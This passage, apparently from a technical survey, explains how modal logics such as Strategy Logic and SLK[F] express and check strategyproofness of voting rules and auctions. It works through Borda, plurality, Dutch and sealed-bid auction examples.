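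The second run uses the Borda rule with three candidates, which are numbered in the program but lettered here. The true rankings are *c, a, b* for voter 1, *c, b, a* for voter 2 and *a, b, c* for voter 3. When everyone votes honestly, *c* wins with four points against three for *a* and two for *b*. The program reports that the honest profile is a Nash equilibrium but not a dominance equilibrium, and that the rule is not strategyproof.

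It does not print a reason, but the scores explain the result. Voters 1 and 2 get their favourite, *c*, while voter 3 already gives *c* no points and cannot raise *a* or *b* above three points. Suppose instead that voter 1 had submitted *c, b, a*. Voter 3's honest ballot would still elect *c*, but submitting *b, a, c* would tie *b* with *c* at four points. If ties go to the alphabetically first candidate, which is consistent with the prototype's results, *b* would win and voter 3 would gain. Voter 3's honest ballot is therefore a best response to the actual ballots but not a dominant strategy.

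If voter 1's true ranking had been *c, b, a*, the altered profile would have been honest but not a Nash equilibrium. More generally, if a rule accepts every ranking from every voter, any rankings the others submit could be their true ones. Such a rule is therefore strategyproof exactly when honesty is a Nash equilibrium for every true profile. Checking a single true profile, as in the Borda run, is not enough to show that a rule is strategyproof.

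The program also lists all the Nash equilibria for these true rankings, which are 31 of the 216 profiles. In one of them, all three voters submit *b, c, a* and *b* wins, although nobody truly ranks *b* first, and no voter can change this result alone.

### Proving classical theorems in the logic

The same language can express the other conditions in the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. Every candidate can win if ◇<sub>N</sub>x is true for each candidate *x*. A voter is not a dictator if, at some state, the winner is not at the top of that voter's ballot. A logician can therefore try to derive impossibility theorems about voting inside the logic, as well as test individual rules.

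*Proving classical theorems of social choice theory in modal logic* (Ciná and Endriss, 2016) does this for three theorems, using the part of the language that describes ballots and leaving out ◆<sub>i</sub>. Earlier work on such logics often relied on completeness, which means that a logic can prove everything true in its models. Since economists had already proved Arrow's theorem, a proof of it had to exist in any complete logic that could express it. Ciná and Endriss instead show how to write out the proof from the axioms. They also treat the Muller-Satterthwaite theorem and Sen's theorem, on the conflict between respecting unanimous preferences and leaving private matters to the individual.

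The Muller-Satterthwaite theorem is about *monotonic* voting rules. If *x* wins under a monotonic rule and the ballots then change, *x* still wins as long as no voter has moved a candidate from below *x* to above *x*. The theorem states that, with at least three candidates, a monotonic rule either is a dictatorship or has a candidate who can never win.

This is close to the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. Troquard and colleagues connect the two through the result that, when voters may hold any strict ranking, a rule is monotonic if and only if it is strategyproof. One can therefore test strategyproofness with a formula about ballots alone. Troquard and colleagues overstate this slightly by presenting the two formulas as equivalent at every state. At a dishonest profile, STRPROOF is vacuously true even for three-candidate plurality, while the monotonicity formula is false. The equivalence holds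 for rules as a whole. It also depends on voters being free to hold any ranking, so it need not hold when their preferences are restricted.

Ciná and Endriss leave out the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem because the part of the language they use cannot express true preferences. They expect that the theorem can be proved in the full logic by showing that strategyproofness implies monotonicity and then applying the Muller-Satterthwaite theorem. When they wrote, no automatic prover existed for the logic, so they also gave a translation into propositional logic, which has fast solvers.

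### What the voters know

In the plurality example, voter 3 benefits from lying only because voter 1 votes for *b*. If voter 1 voted for *c*, an honest vote by voter 3 would elect *c*, voter 3's favourite. A vote for *b* would instead cause another three-way tie and elect *a*, the worst result for voter 3. Lying is therefore risky if voter 3 cannot tell whether voter 1 will choose *b* or *c*, and a reliable opinion poll would remove that risk.

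BR<sub>3</sub> is false in the example because voter 3 has a profitable lie, whether or not voter 3 knows enough to identify it. What voters know affects how often they will lie under the many rules that are not strategyproof. It does not matter under a strategyproof rule, because honesty is best whatever the others do.

Logicians have therefore added knowledge to logics of voting. Chopra's *Strategic Voting and Election Season Polls* (2012) reproduces the abstract of a paper that uses one operator for knowledge and another for strategizing. Van Eijck's *PDL as a Multi-Agent Strategy Logic* adapts Propositional Dynamic Logic, which was invented for reasoning about programs, so that formulas can refer to the strategies of groups. The resulting language can express central notions of voting theory, and van Eijck also adds knowledge to it.

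More expressive logics can be harder to automate. *Reasoning about strategic voting in modal logic quickly becomes undecidable* (Parmann and Ågotnes 2021) addresses the extreme case, in which no algorithm can answer every question in the language. Voters' knowledge is one possible cause, but the ballots themselves may also be a cause. *10 June 2011, Computational Social Choice Seminar, Erik Parmann* (ILLC 2011), the abstract of a talk at the Institute for Logic, Language and Computation in Amsterdam, connects a very simple fragment of a voting logic with "products of S5 frames". These are grids with one dimension per voter, in which changing a voter's ballot means moving along that voter's dimension. The logic of such grids is undecidable if they have three or more dimensions and there is no limit on their size.

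Troquard and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the candidates in advance, which limits the number of ballots and so the size of the grid. Even if the logic were undecidable, a program could still check one particular rule in a finite model, because undecidability affects the task of deciding whether a formula is true in all models of every size.

### Biprofile deviation logic

Troquard and colleagues store the true rankings in the model and the ballots in the state. Alpay and Başaran put both in the state, which becomes a pair (R, P) of a true profile R and a submitted profile P. A coalition can change its part of P but never R. One model then covers all the true profiles, but it has many more states, 46,656 instead of 216 for three voters and three candidates.

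With this arrangement the formula for manipulation becomes very short. Voter *i* can manipulate if, for some candidates *x* and *y*, three things are true:

- *x* wins at the current state;
- *i* truly prefers *y* to *x*;
- *i* can make *y* win by changing only *i*'s own ballot.

A rule is strategyproof if and only if this formula is false for every voter at every honest state (R, R). The definition needs no separate clause for dominance because, as the Borda example illustrated, checking every honest profile already covers everything the other voters might submit.

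Alpay and Başaran also prove a completeness theorem, but only for the operators that change ballots. Under the laws for these operators, each coalition can undo and combine its own changes, the empty coalition changes nothing, and a larger coalition can do whatever a smaller one can. A change by C followed by a change by D is equivalent to one change by C and D together. The proof system derives exactly the formulas that are true in every structure obeying these laws. The theorem does not cover facts about winners or preferences, so it provides no new way to prove a rule strategyproof. Troquard and colleagues had already proved completeness for a language that includes both, though only for a fixed list of candidates. Alpay and Başaran leave open how hard it is to decide whether a formula can be true in a structure obeying their laws.

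The manipulation witnesses are probably more useful in practice. When a check fails, Alpay and Başaran store the true profile, the submitted profile, the coalition, its new ballots and the two winners. In the plurality example, the record contains the true profile, voter 3, the ballot *b, a, c*, and the winners *a* and *b*. A person can verify it by counting the votes under both profiles and checking voter 3's true ranking. If someone later changes the election, a program can replay the record and, if the manipulation no longer works, report why, for example because the winner is different or the rule no longer allows that ballot.

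These records are particularly helpful when a rule starts to accept more kinds of ballot. Alpay and Başaran consider five voters choosing among *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, which are arranged on a line. The rule elects the median favourite and is strategyproof as long as every ranking fits the line. With favourites *a, b, b, c, d*, it elects *b*. Now suppose the rule also accepts the ballot *d, b, c, a*, which does not fit the line, from the fifth voter, and then elects *c*. The fifth voter, who truly prefers *c* to *b*, can now manipulate the rule by casting that ballot.

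Alpay and Başaran prove that every new manipulation must use a profile that the old rule did not accept, if the voters' true rankings still fit the line. The proof is short because the extension leaves all the old results unchanged, but the theorem can save a lot of work. Each voter has 24 possible rankings, 8 of which fit the line, so accepting every ranking increases the number of profiles from 32,768 to 7,962,624. One voter's lie can introduce only one ballot that does not fit the line, so a check for individual manipulation needs to consider only 327,680 of the new profiles, about 4%.

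### What a single round leaves out

In all the models that Troquard and colleagues consider, a voter's strategy is one complete ranking, chosen once. This excludes elections in which people vote again after seeing a first result. A voter in a two-round election may plan to support *b* if *a* is eliminated and *c* otherwise, and no single ballot in the logic can represent that plan. The revelation principle only partly solves this problem, because the direct-revelation mechanism it yields is not the procedure people will use.

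Strict rankings also fit auctions badly. A bidder who loses a second-price auction pays nothing and usually doesn't care which rival wins, but the logic requires every voter to prefer one of any two outcomes. The logic also has no numbers, so it cannot subtract a payment from a value. Because each profile has exactly one winner, it cannot represent the rule that draws a ballot at random.

Troquard acknowledges that results hold only for the numbers of voters and candidates checked, as with any finite model. A game graph, however, can represent several rounds of play and include prices and utilities in its positions.

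## A mechanism as a game graph with numbers, and the language that describes it

A logic for checking auctions with several rounds has to compare strategies, calculate with prices and represent what bidders cannot see. *(Logic-based) Automated Mechanism Design* (Mittelmann, Maubert and colleagues, 2024) names these requirements and proposes SLK[F], a language that meets them all. SLK[F] builds on Strategy Logic and SL[F], and adds limits on what agents can observe.

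### Strategies as variables

Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman, in *Strategy Logic*, a conference paper from 2007, replaced ATL's coalition operator with quantifiers over strategies. In a game between players 1 and 2, the ATL formula ⟨⟨1⟩⟩φ becomes

∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

which means that player 1 has a strategy *x* such that, for every strategy *y* of player 2, φ holds on the play that *x* and *y* produce. Because the strategy now has a name, a formula can use it more than once. For example,

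∃x (∃y₁ (always *p*)(x, y₁) and ∃y₂ (always *q*)(x, y₂))

means that player 1 has a single strategy under which player 2 can keep *p* true forever and can also, by playing differently, keep *q* true forever. No formula of ATL, or even of ATL*, has this meaning. Laroussinie's server, which needs one strategy that works for every agent, poses the same kind of problem.

In *A Look Back at Strategy Logic*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman (2026) explain that they wanted a logic for Nash equilibria, which they say ATL and ATL* cannot express. Their original paper is more precise, showing that if two players each have a goal that is either met or missed, ATL* can express that an equilibrium exists, although the translated formula may be enormously longer. But ATL* has no names for strategies, so it cannot express that a particular pair of strategies is an equilibrium.

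The 2007 logic covered only two players, who took turns. Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2011), in *Reasoning About Strategies*, extended it to any number of agents moving at the same time, and separated the choice of a strategy from its use. A quantifier such as ∃x chooses a strategy, and a *binding* (a, x) assigns it to agent *a*. With three processes *a*, *b* and *c*, the formula

∃x ∃y ∀z (a, x)(b, y)(c, z) always not *fail*

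means that *a* and *b* can together prevent a failure, whatever *c* does. If (b, x) replaces (b, y), then *a* and *b* have to manage it with the same strategy. The order of the quantifiers matters too. If the formula starts with ∃x ∀z ∃y instead, *b*'s strategy may depend on *c*'s entire plan, as if *b* had a spy in *c*'s camp.

Bindings overcome the obstacle described earlier for ATL. A formula can keep Bob bound to one strategy while comparing the outcomes when Ann follows *s* and when she follows *t*.

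Chatterjee and colleagues have reservations about the extension to simultaneous moves because, they argue, strategies without randomness do not capture what it means to move simultaneously. In ∃x ∀y, the strategy *y* can be chosen in response to *x*, as if Bob had seen Ann's sealed bid. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who cannot randomise can always be beaten by such a reply. This does little harm for dominance, because a dominant strategy has to withstand every reply anyway. Nash equilibria are more affected, because some games have one only if the players can randomise.

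### Numbers in place of true and false

In Strategy Logic every formula is either true or false. The formula "Ann eventually gets the painting for less than it is worth to her" is equally true whether she pays 2 or 9. *Reasoning about Quality and Fuzziness of Strategic Behaviours* (Bouyer, Kupferman and colleagues, 2019) introduced SL[F], in which a formula has a *satisfaction value* between 0 and 1. Basic facts such as the current price have a number at each position, and functions combine these numbers. F is the set of functions that formulas may use, so SL[F] is a family of logics, one for each choice of functions.

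One of their examples scores how well a system answers requests. A weighted average gives 1 if the system grants a request at once and keeps the grant in force for two steps, 2/3 if the grant comes at once but lasts only one step, and 1/3 if it comes a step late. An auction needs simpler functions, mainly subtraction to compute a utility from a valuation and a payment, and comparison to find the higher of two utilities.

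In SL[F], every agent still sees everything, so Ann's strategy in an auction could depend on Bob's private valuation. Earlier versions of Strategy Logic allowed hidden information but had no numbers. Maubert and colleagues combined the two in 2021 as SLK[F], where the K stands for knowledge. The 2025 article by Mittelmann and colleagues, in volume 339 of *Artificial Intelligence*, combines this approach to checking mechanisms with methods for generating them from formulas.

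### What each SLK[F] formula is worth

The language has seven constructs. The table gives the value of each at a position *v* once every agent has a strategy, which fixes the rest of the play.

| Construct | Reading | Value at *v* |
|---|---|---|
| p | a basic fact or quantity | the number the model attaches to *p* at *v* |
| ∃s<sub>a</sub> φ | agent *a* has a strategy s<sub>a</sub> for φ | the maximum of φ over all strategies open to *a* |
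| (a, s<sub>a</sub>)φ | φ, when *a* follows s<sub>a</sub> | the value of φ after *a* switches to s<sub>a</sub> |
| K<sub>a</sub>φ | *a* knows φ | the minimum of φ over all positions that *a* cannot tell apart from *v* |
| f(φ₁, …, φₘ) | a function from F | *f* applied to the values of φ₁, …, φₘ |
| next φ | φ at the next position | the value of φ one step later |
| φ₁ until φ₂ | φ₁ up to the point where φ₂ holds | a supremum of minima, given below |

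The strategy quantifier is a maximum because "there is a strategy" now means "the highest value that can be achieved with some strategy". Knowledge is a minimum because an agent can be sure only of the lowest value compatible with what the agent sees. For instance, if φ is Bob's type, K<sub>Ann</sub>φ is the lowest value Bob's type could have, given what Ann sees.

For "until", let π₀, π₁, π₂, … be the positions on the play from *v* onwards. The value of φ₁ until φ₂ is

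sup<sub>i ≥ 0</sub> min( value of φ₂ at π<sub>i</sub>, min<sub>0 ≤ j < i</sub> value of φ₁ at π<sub>j</sub> )

The value of "φ₁ until φ₂" is the supremum (the least upper bound), over all positions in the play, of the lower of two numbers: the value of φ₂ at that position and the lowest value φ₁ has had before it. A finite model produces only finitely many values, so the supremum is the highest of these results. In an example from Bouyer and colleagues, a drone carries an artefact to safety while a hostile drone pursues it. If the artefact arrives, the value of "distance between the drones until safe" is the shortest distance between them on the way.

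The other temporal operators follow from this one. "Eventually φ" is the highest value φ takes from now on, and "always φ" is the lowest.

SL[F] uses values from 0 to 1, with 0 for false and 1 − x for "not". Maubert and colleagues use −1 to 1 instead, so that −1 is false, 1 is true, and "not" changes the sign. "And" is still the minimum and "or" the maximum. The wider range can represent sellers, whose allocations and payments are negative because they hand over goods and receive money, and buyers who overpay and end up with negative utility. Maubert and colleagues say the change does not affect the model-checking problem.

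A modeller has to scale real amounts to fit the range. If no bid can exceed 20, Ann's valuation of 10 becomes 0.5 and a payment of 7 becomes 0.35. Addition and subtraction cut off any result outside the range, so totals of 1.2 and 1.5 would both become 1 if the scale were poorly chosen. Comparisons such as "at most" return only 1 or −1, so a formula that compares two utilities still gives a yes-or-no answer.

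### Five conditions for a mechanism

The models of SLK[F] are *weighted concurrent game structures*. They have the positions, joint actions and transitions of an ordinary concurrent game structure, but they assign each basic fact a number from −1 to 1 at every position. They may have several initial positions. Each agent has an *observation relation*, which links the positions it cannot tell apart.

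For auctions, Maubert and colleagues require basic facts for how much of each good an agent receives, what the agent pays, the agent's type, and whether play has ended (marked *ter*). A weighted concurrent game structure with these facts is a mechanism if it meets five conditions.

1. It has one initial position for each type profile.
2. Types never change during play.
3. Each agent knows their own type. If an agent cannot tell two positions apart, the agent's type is the same in both.
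4. Every play reaches a final position, where *ter* is 1 and every joint action leads back to the same position.
5. At every other position, *ter* is −1.

A type profile and one strategy per agent then determine exactly one final position, whose allocations and payments are the outcome. The fourth condition rules out, for example, an auction in which the price stops falling and everyone can wait forever. Maubert and colleagues write the definition for goods and payments but note that abstract choices can replace them, which extends the definition to any deterministic mechanism, including an election.

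### A Dutch auction with two bidders

Maubert and colleagues illustrate the definition with a Dutch auction for a single good, in which the price starts at 1 and falls in equal steps. They draw part of the graph for two bidders and a step of 1/3, so the possible prices are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. To complete the example, suppose the good is worth either 2/3 or 1 to Ann and either 1/3 or 2/3 to Bob. There are then four type profiles and so four initial positions.

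A position records the price, who has the good, whether the auction is over, and both types. If Ann's type is 1 and Bob's is 1/3, the initial position is

⟨1, (0, 0), −1, (1, 1/3)⟩

where (0, 0) means that neither bidder has the good and −1 is the value of *ter*. (The 2021 paper prints 0 for this marker in the initial positions, which its own fifth condition excludes. The 2024 slides have −1.) In each round both bidders choose *bid* or *wait* at the same time.

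| Ann | Bob | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| wait | wait | the price falls by 1/3, or, if it is already 0, the auction ends without a sale |
| bid | wait | Ann gets the good at the current price and the auction ends |
| wait | bid | Bob gets the good at the current price and the auction ends |
| bid | bid | a fixed order of the bidders decides; here Ann comes first and gets the good |

The winner pays the current price and the other bidder pays nothing. After the auction ends, the bidders can still formally choose *bid* or *wait*, but neither action has any effect.

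For each type profile, play can reach 13 positions. Four are open, one for each price. The other nine are final, with the good either sold to Ann or Bob at one of the four prices or left unsold. The model therefore has 52 reachable positions, and each additional type for either bidder adds more.

Suppose Ann's type is 1, she bids when the price reaches 2/3, and Bob waits. The formula util<sub>Ann</sub> gives her utility at each position. The value of "eventually (*ter* and util<sub>Ann</sub>)" comes from three positions:

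- at price 1, *ter* is −1 and her utility is 0, so the minimum is −1;
- at price 2/3, before the bids take effect, the minimum is again −1;
- at the final position, *ter* is 1 and her utility is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, so the minimum is 1/3.

The highest of these is 1/3, which is what Ann earns from the auction.

This calculation depends on the fifth condition. Suppose instead that Ann's type is 2/3 and she bids at once, at price 1. Her final utility is −1/3, which is also the value the formula gives. Without *ter*, "eventually util<sub>Ann</sub>" would take the highest utility at any point on the play, so the formula would give 0, her utility before bidding. Mittelmann (2022), in *Formally Reasoning about Strategies in Mechanisms*, prints a Nash equilibrium formula in this shorter form and refers readers to the 2021 paper for the details. The longer form is the one to use for running the check.

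In the same model, if Ann bids at 1/3 and Bob never bids, "price until *ter*" has the value 1/3, the lowest price the auctioneer asked before the end.

### What the bidders can observe

Ann sees the price, who has the good, whether the auction is over, and her own type, but not Bob's type. Her observation relation therefore links any two positions that differ only in Bob's type, and Bob's relation links any two that differ only in Ann's. SLK[F] allows only *uniform* strategies, which prescribe the same action at any two positions the agent cannot tell apart. Ann could not follow a strategy that broke this rule, because at some positions she would not know which action it prescribed.

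Suppose Ann's type is 1 and Bob bids as soon as the price is no higher than his own type. The table shows Ann's utility for each price at which she might plan to bid and each of Bob's two possible types.

| Ann plans to bid at | If Bob's type is 1/3 | If Bob's type is 2/3 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ann would like to bid at 2/3 if Bob's type is 2/3 and hold out for 1/3 if it is 1/3. No uniform strategy does this, because the two positions at price 2/3 look the same to her. The highest utility she can be sure of is 1/3, which is the value of

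∃s<sub>Ann</sub> (Ann, s<sub>Ann</sub>) K<sub>Ann</sub> eventually (*ter* and util<sub>Ann</sub>)

when Bob follows the strategy described. The quantifier picks out the row with the highest minimum, and K<sub>Ann</sub> takes the minimum within each row.

Uniformity alone does not ensure that Ann can identify a good strategy. The model checker evaluates a formula at one initial position at a time, where Bob's type is already fixed. "Ann has a strategy that is a best response to Bob's" therefore has value 1 at both initial positions where her type is 1, because a different strategy can be chosen at each. "Ann has a strategy that she *knows* is a best response" has value −1, because K<sub>Ann</sub> requires the same strategy to be a best response whichever type Bob has, and no row of the table is best in both columns. If strategies did not have to be uniform, the second formula would wrongly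 have value 1. To express what bidders can deliberately achieve, a designer needs both uniform strategies and the knowledge operator, with the operator inside the strategy quantifier.

The need for uniform strategies also explains a difference in notation. In the logic of Mogavero and colleagues, a strategy variable is not tied to any agent until a binding assigns it, so two agents can share one strategy. In SLK[F], each variable is tied to a particular agent from the start, because that agent's observations limit which strategies the variable can stand for. This rules out shared strategies, which Maubert and colleagues do not need for auctions.

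Knowledge in SLK[F] comes only from observation. Suppose Bob always bids once the price falls to his type, and he has just not bid at 2/3. Ann could work out from his strategy that his type is 1/3. But K<sub>Ann</sub> still covers the position where the price is 1/3 and Bob's type is 2/3, even though his strategy would never lead there. A designer who wants to represent what Ann could infer from Bob's strategy has to build that into the model.

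Strategies in SLK[F] are also *memoryless*, which means they depend only on the current position, whereas strategies in SL[F] can depend on the whole history of play. The restriction makes no difference in this auction. While the auction is open, both bidders must have waited at every earlier price, so the current price determines the history. Mittelmann considers memoryless strategies sufficient for one-shot and English auctions, but not for a series of auctions in which bidders learn from their rivals' earlier behavior.

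### Rules without strategies

The Auction Description Language (ADL) lets us write a mechanism's rules directly, which is less clumsy than drawing a graph with 52 positions for rules that fit into a short table. Mittelmann and Perrussel's *Auction Description Language (ADL)* bases it on a language for describing games to general game-playing programs, and adds numbers, payments and allocations. ADL formulas can express that an action is legal, that an agent performs it, that an agent wins, or what will be true in the next state.

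They describe an English auction with twelve rules. Under one, the current bid rises by a fixed increment if at least one bidder accepts, and under another, losing bidders pay and receive nothing. The number of bidders, the increment and the starting bid are parameters, so the rules describe a family of auctions. In the doctoral thesis *Logiques pour la Représentation et la Conception d'Enchères*, Mittelmann (2022) gives a practical reason for wanting such a language. Automated bidders usually work in only one kind of market, but a program that could process a description of the rules could move between markets.

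ADL has no variables or quantifiers for strategies. A program evaluates each formula at one stage of one play, so the language can express that Ann wins and pays 2/3, but not that she would have done better by waiting. Mittelmann and Perrussel define a rational bidder as one who always tries to maximise a private value minus the payment, but this is an assumption about the players that no ADL formula can express. The thesis later adds operators for knowledge and for the effects of actions to describe bidders with limited powers of reasoning.

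For checking strategyproofness, ADL is therefore more useful for describing the model than for stating the property. Maubert and colleagues suggest generating the game graph from an ADL description, but leave open how this would affect how much computation the check needs.

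## Strategyproofness as a formula of Strategy Logic

The bindings of SLK[F] let a formula compare what an agent earns from two strategies while the other agents' strategies stay the same. Maubert and colleagues use this to write formulas for dominant strategies and Nash equilibria, and they express strategyproofness with the dominance formula.

### Final utility

Agent *a*'s utility at a position is the value of

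util<sub>a</sub> = v<sub>a</sub>(allocation, type<sub>a</sub>) − pay<sub>a</sub>

where the valuation function v<sub>a</sub> and the minus sign both belong to F, and the model supplies the allocation, type and payment. Only the utility at the end of play matters, so the formulas below all use

final<sub>a</sub> = eventually (*ter* and util<sub>a</sub>)

The previous section's calculation for one play of the Dutch auction applies to every play. Each position before the end contributes −1, and the final position contributes agent *a*'s utility. Since no utility is below −1, the highest of these values is that utility.

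### Dominant strategies and Nash equilibria

The formula for s<sub>a</sub> being a dominant strategy for agent *a* is

DS(s<sub>a</sub>, a) = ∀t [ (a, t<sub>a</sub>)(−a, t<sub>−a</sub>) final<sub>a</sub> ≤ (a, s<sub>a</sub>)(−a, t<sub>−a</sub>) final<sub>a</sub> ]

where −a stands for all the agents except *a*.

| Piece | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ∀t | for every alternative strategy t<sub>a</sub> for *a* and every list t<sub>−a</sub> of strategies for the others |
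| (a, t<sub>a</sub>)(−a, t<sub>−a</sub>) final<sub>a</sub> | what *a* gets by following the alternative |
| (a, s<sub>a</sub>)(−a, t<sub>−a</sub>) final<sub>a</sub> | what *a* gets by following s<sub>a</sub> against the same strategies |
| ≤ | 1 if the first amount is no higher than the second, otherwise −1 |

The same list t<sub>−a</sub> appears on both sides of the comparison, which ATL cannot express. The quantifier ∀ abbreviates "not ∃ not". Because "not" changes the sign, ∃ takes a maximum and ∀ takes a minimum, so a single profitable deviation gives the whole formula the value −1. The comparison is outside the temporal operators because its two sides belong to different plays, each with its own final position.

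A list *s* of strategies, one per agent, is a dominant-strategy equilibrium if each strategy in it is dominant:

DSE(s) = for every agent *a*, DS(s<sub>a</sub>, a)

This does for strategies what DOM does for ballots in the voting logic of Troquard and colleagues. The formula for Nash equilibrium is

NE(s) = for every agent *a*, ∀t [ (−a, s<sub>−a</sub>)(a, t) final<sub>a</sub> ≤ (everyone, s) final<sub>a</sub> ]

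Here *t* is a single strategy for *a*, and the others follow their strategies from *s* on both sides. In DS, by contrast, the others may do anything. Each of the two equilibrium formulas has value 1 if and only if the strategies assigned to *s* form an equilibrium of that kind from the given position.

Maubert and colleagues also suggest testing whether a Nash equilibrium is unique by looking for two different assignments that both give the formula value 1. (They print DSE there, where they presumably mean NE.) The test is too strict for models with several types. A strategy also prescribes what an agent would do if it had a different type, so changing that part produces a second equilibrium with the same play. Comparing the outcomes would be safer.

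### The result for direct-revelation mechanisms

In the game graph of a direct-revelation mechanism, every initial position leads directly to a final position. Agent *a*'s *honest strategy* is to report, at each initial position, the type that *a* has there. This strategy is uniform because agents know their own types.

Maubert and colleagues proved in 2021 that a direct-revelation mechanism is strategyproof if and only if DSE(s) has value 1 at every initial position, where each variable s<sub>a</sub> stands for *a*'s honest strategy.

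The proof is short because the formula closely follows the definition. Each initial position determines every agent's true type. For each type, an agent has a uniform strategy that always reports it, so the quantifier ∀t covers every combination of reports. Each comparison is then an instance of the inequality that defined strategyproofness at the start, where t<sub>a</sub> gives agent a's false report and t<sub>−a</sub> gives the other agents' reports.

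The formula contains no knowledge operator, and adding one would change nothing. If a rule uses only the reports, Ann's comparisons don't depend on Bob's true type, so if her honest report is dominant, she knows that it is. But she may have a best response to Bob's actual strategy without knowing which it is, as the Dutch auction showed.

### Two bidders with three types

Suppose Ann and Bob bid for one painting, each has type 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and ties go to Ann. The winner's valuation is their type and the loser's is 0. The model has nine initial positions, one for each pair of types. Under either the first-price or the second-price rule, the nine possible pairs of reports lead from each initial position to five different final positions, so the model has 9 + 9 × 5 = 54 positions.

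In the initial position where Ann's type is 1 and Bob's is 2/3, if both are honest under the second-price rule, Ann wins, pays 2/3 and has utility 1/3. She would not gain by reporting 2/3, which would win the tie at the same price, or 1/3, which would lose her the painting. This covers only one report by Bob, but DS(s<sub>Ann</sub>, Ann) requires that she cannot gain by misreporting against any of his three possible reports. The table gives Ann's final utility for every pair of reports when her type is 1.

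| Ann reports | Second-price: Bob reports 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | First-price: Bob reports 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

Under the second-price rule, no entry is higher than the honest one in its column, so DS(s<sub>Ann</sub>, Ann) has value 1. Bob's honest report is also dominant. With type 2/3, he gains 1/3 if Ann reports 1/3, and otherwise he can do no better than 0. DSE(s) therefore has value 1 at this position, as it does at the other eight.

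Under the first-price rule, Ann always pays her full valuation if she reports it truthfully, which leaves her with 0. If Bob reports 2/3, she could report 2/3 as well, win the tie and keep 1/3. The comparison "1/3 ≤ 0" has value −1, and so does DSE(s).

The same position shows how the two equilibrium formulas differ. Suppose Ann reports 2/3 under the first-price rule and Bob truthfully reports 2/3. Any other report would lower Ann's utility, and Bob could win only by paying 1 for something worth 2/3 to him, so NE has value 1. DSE has value −1 because, if Bob had reported 1/3, Ann would have had higher utility from reporting 1/3 as well.

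The result requires checking *every* initial position, as the first-price auction shows. If Ann's type is 1/3 and Bob's is 1/3 or 2/3, neither can gain by lying, and DSE(s) has value 1. A designer who checked only those two positions would wrongly conclude that the first-price auction is strategyproof.

Checking all nine positions repeats some comparisons. Each of the two bidders has two possible lies against three possible reports by the other, which makes 12 comparisons per position and 108 in all. Only 36 are different, because a bidder's utility does not depend on the other's true type. Checking the shorter formula NE(s) with honest strategies would make each of these 36 comparisons once and give the same overall verdict because, as with voting rules, whatever Bob reports could be his true type.

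### Two ways to get the model wrong

Whether the second-price rule is strategyproof depends on a modelling choice, which is to give the loser a valuation of 0. In one example, Maubert and colleagues represent winning as 1 and losing as −1, and suggest multiplying this number by the agent's type to get the valuation. A losing bidder with type 2/3 then has a valuation of −2/3, and the second-price rule is not strategyproof. Suppose Ann's type is 2/3 and Bob reports 1. If Ann reports her true type, she loses and her utility is −2/3. If she reports 1, she wins the tie, pays 1 and has a utility of −1/3. Elsewhere in the same paper, in the definition of the first-price rule and in the Dutch auction, a losing bidder's allocation is 0, which avoids the problem.

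Another error, which is harder to see, is to let the transition function use the true types. The positions of the model contain them, and none of the five conditions for a mechanism rules this out. Suppose a modeller of the first-price auction picks the winner by the reports but charges the winner their *type*. Every winner then pays what the painting is worth to them, every bidder ends with utility 0 whatever they report, and DSE(s) has value 1 at all nine positions. The check passes even though the first-price auction is not strategyproof, because the modelled auctioneer uses types that a real auctioneer can't observe.

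Taking the types out of the model rules out this error. In *Synthesis of Mechanisms with Strategy Logic*, Mittelmann, Maubert and colleagues (2022) make the type profile θ a parameter of the formula, so that utility becomes util<sub>a</sub>(θ<sub>a</sub>) and the equilibrium formula becomes NE(s, θ). The model then has a single initial position and contains no types for the transition function to use, but the specification needs a separate clause for each type profile, nine in this example.

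### Honesty comes from the assignment

The variables in DSE(s) can stand for any strategies, and only the assignment makes them stand for honest ones. Suppose the auctioneer in the second-price auction converts each report *r* into 4/3 − *r* before applying the rule. A bidder with type 1 should now report 1/3. If the variables stand for "report 4/3 minus your type", DSE(s) has value 1 at every initial position. If they stand for honest reports, it has value −1 at some initial positions, although the model and the formula are the same. Under the first assignment, the painting goes to the right person at the right price, but the auction is not strategyproof because the best report is usually a lie.

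There is also a small technical consequence. Maubert and colleagues define the model-checking problem for *sentences*, which are formulas without free variables, and DSE(s) is not a sentence because nothing inside it quantifies *s*. This does no harm in practice, since their algorithm evaluates a formula under a given assignment and can start from the honest one. A designer who wants a sentence can get one by recording the reports in the final positions:

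∀s [ (everyone, s) next (report<sub>a</sub> = type<sub>a</sub> for every agent *a*) → DSE(s) ]

This formula means that any strategies that lead everyone to report truthfully form a dominant-strategy equilibrium. It is not from the paper. It has value 1 at every initial position under the same condition as before. Recording the reports increases the number of positions from 54 to 90.

### Mechanisms with several stages

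The honest strategy is fairly clear in a sealed-bid auction, but less so in a Dutch auction, where bidders don't report their types. Mittelmann, Murano and Perrussel (2024) state in their lecture slides, *Formal Aspects of Strategic Reasoning and Game Playing*, that the Dutch auction is not strategyproof. Their definition applies only to direct-revelation mechanisms, so to interpret this claim we must first decide what an honest bidder does in a Dutch auction.

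One natural choice is to bid as soon as the price is no higher than one's type. In the Dutch auction of the previous section, where the possible prices are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, if Ann has type 1, she then buys at once and has utility 0. If Bob never bids, she could have waited and bought the painting at price 0, so DS has value −1.

It turns out that no other choice would help. The formula

∃s<sub>Ann</sub> DS(s<sub>Ann</sub>, Ann)

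means that Ann has a dominant strategy of some kind, honest or not, and it also has value −1 when her type is 1. If Bob never bids, her best plan is to wait until the price is 0. If Bob bids at 1/3, her best plan is to bid at 1/3 too and win the tie. Both cases look the same to her while the price is 1/3, so no single strategy is best in both. For mechanisms with several stages, this existential formula is often the more useful one to check, because it does not require anyone to define honesty.

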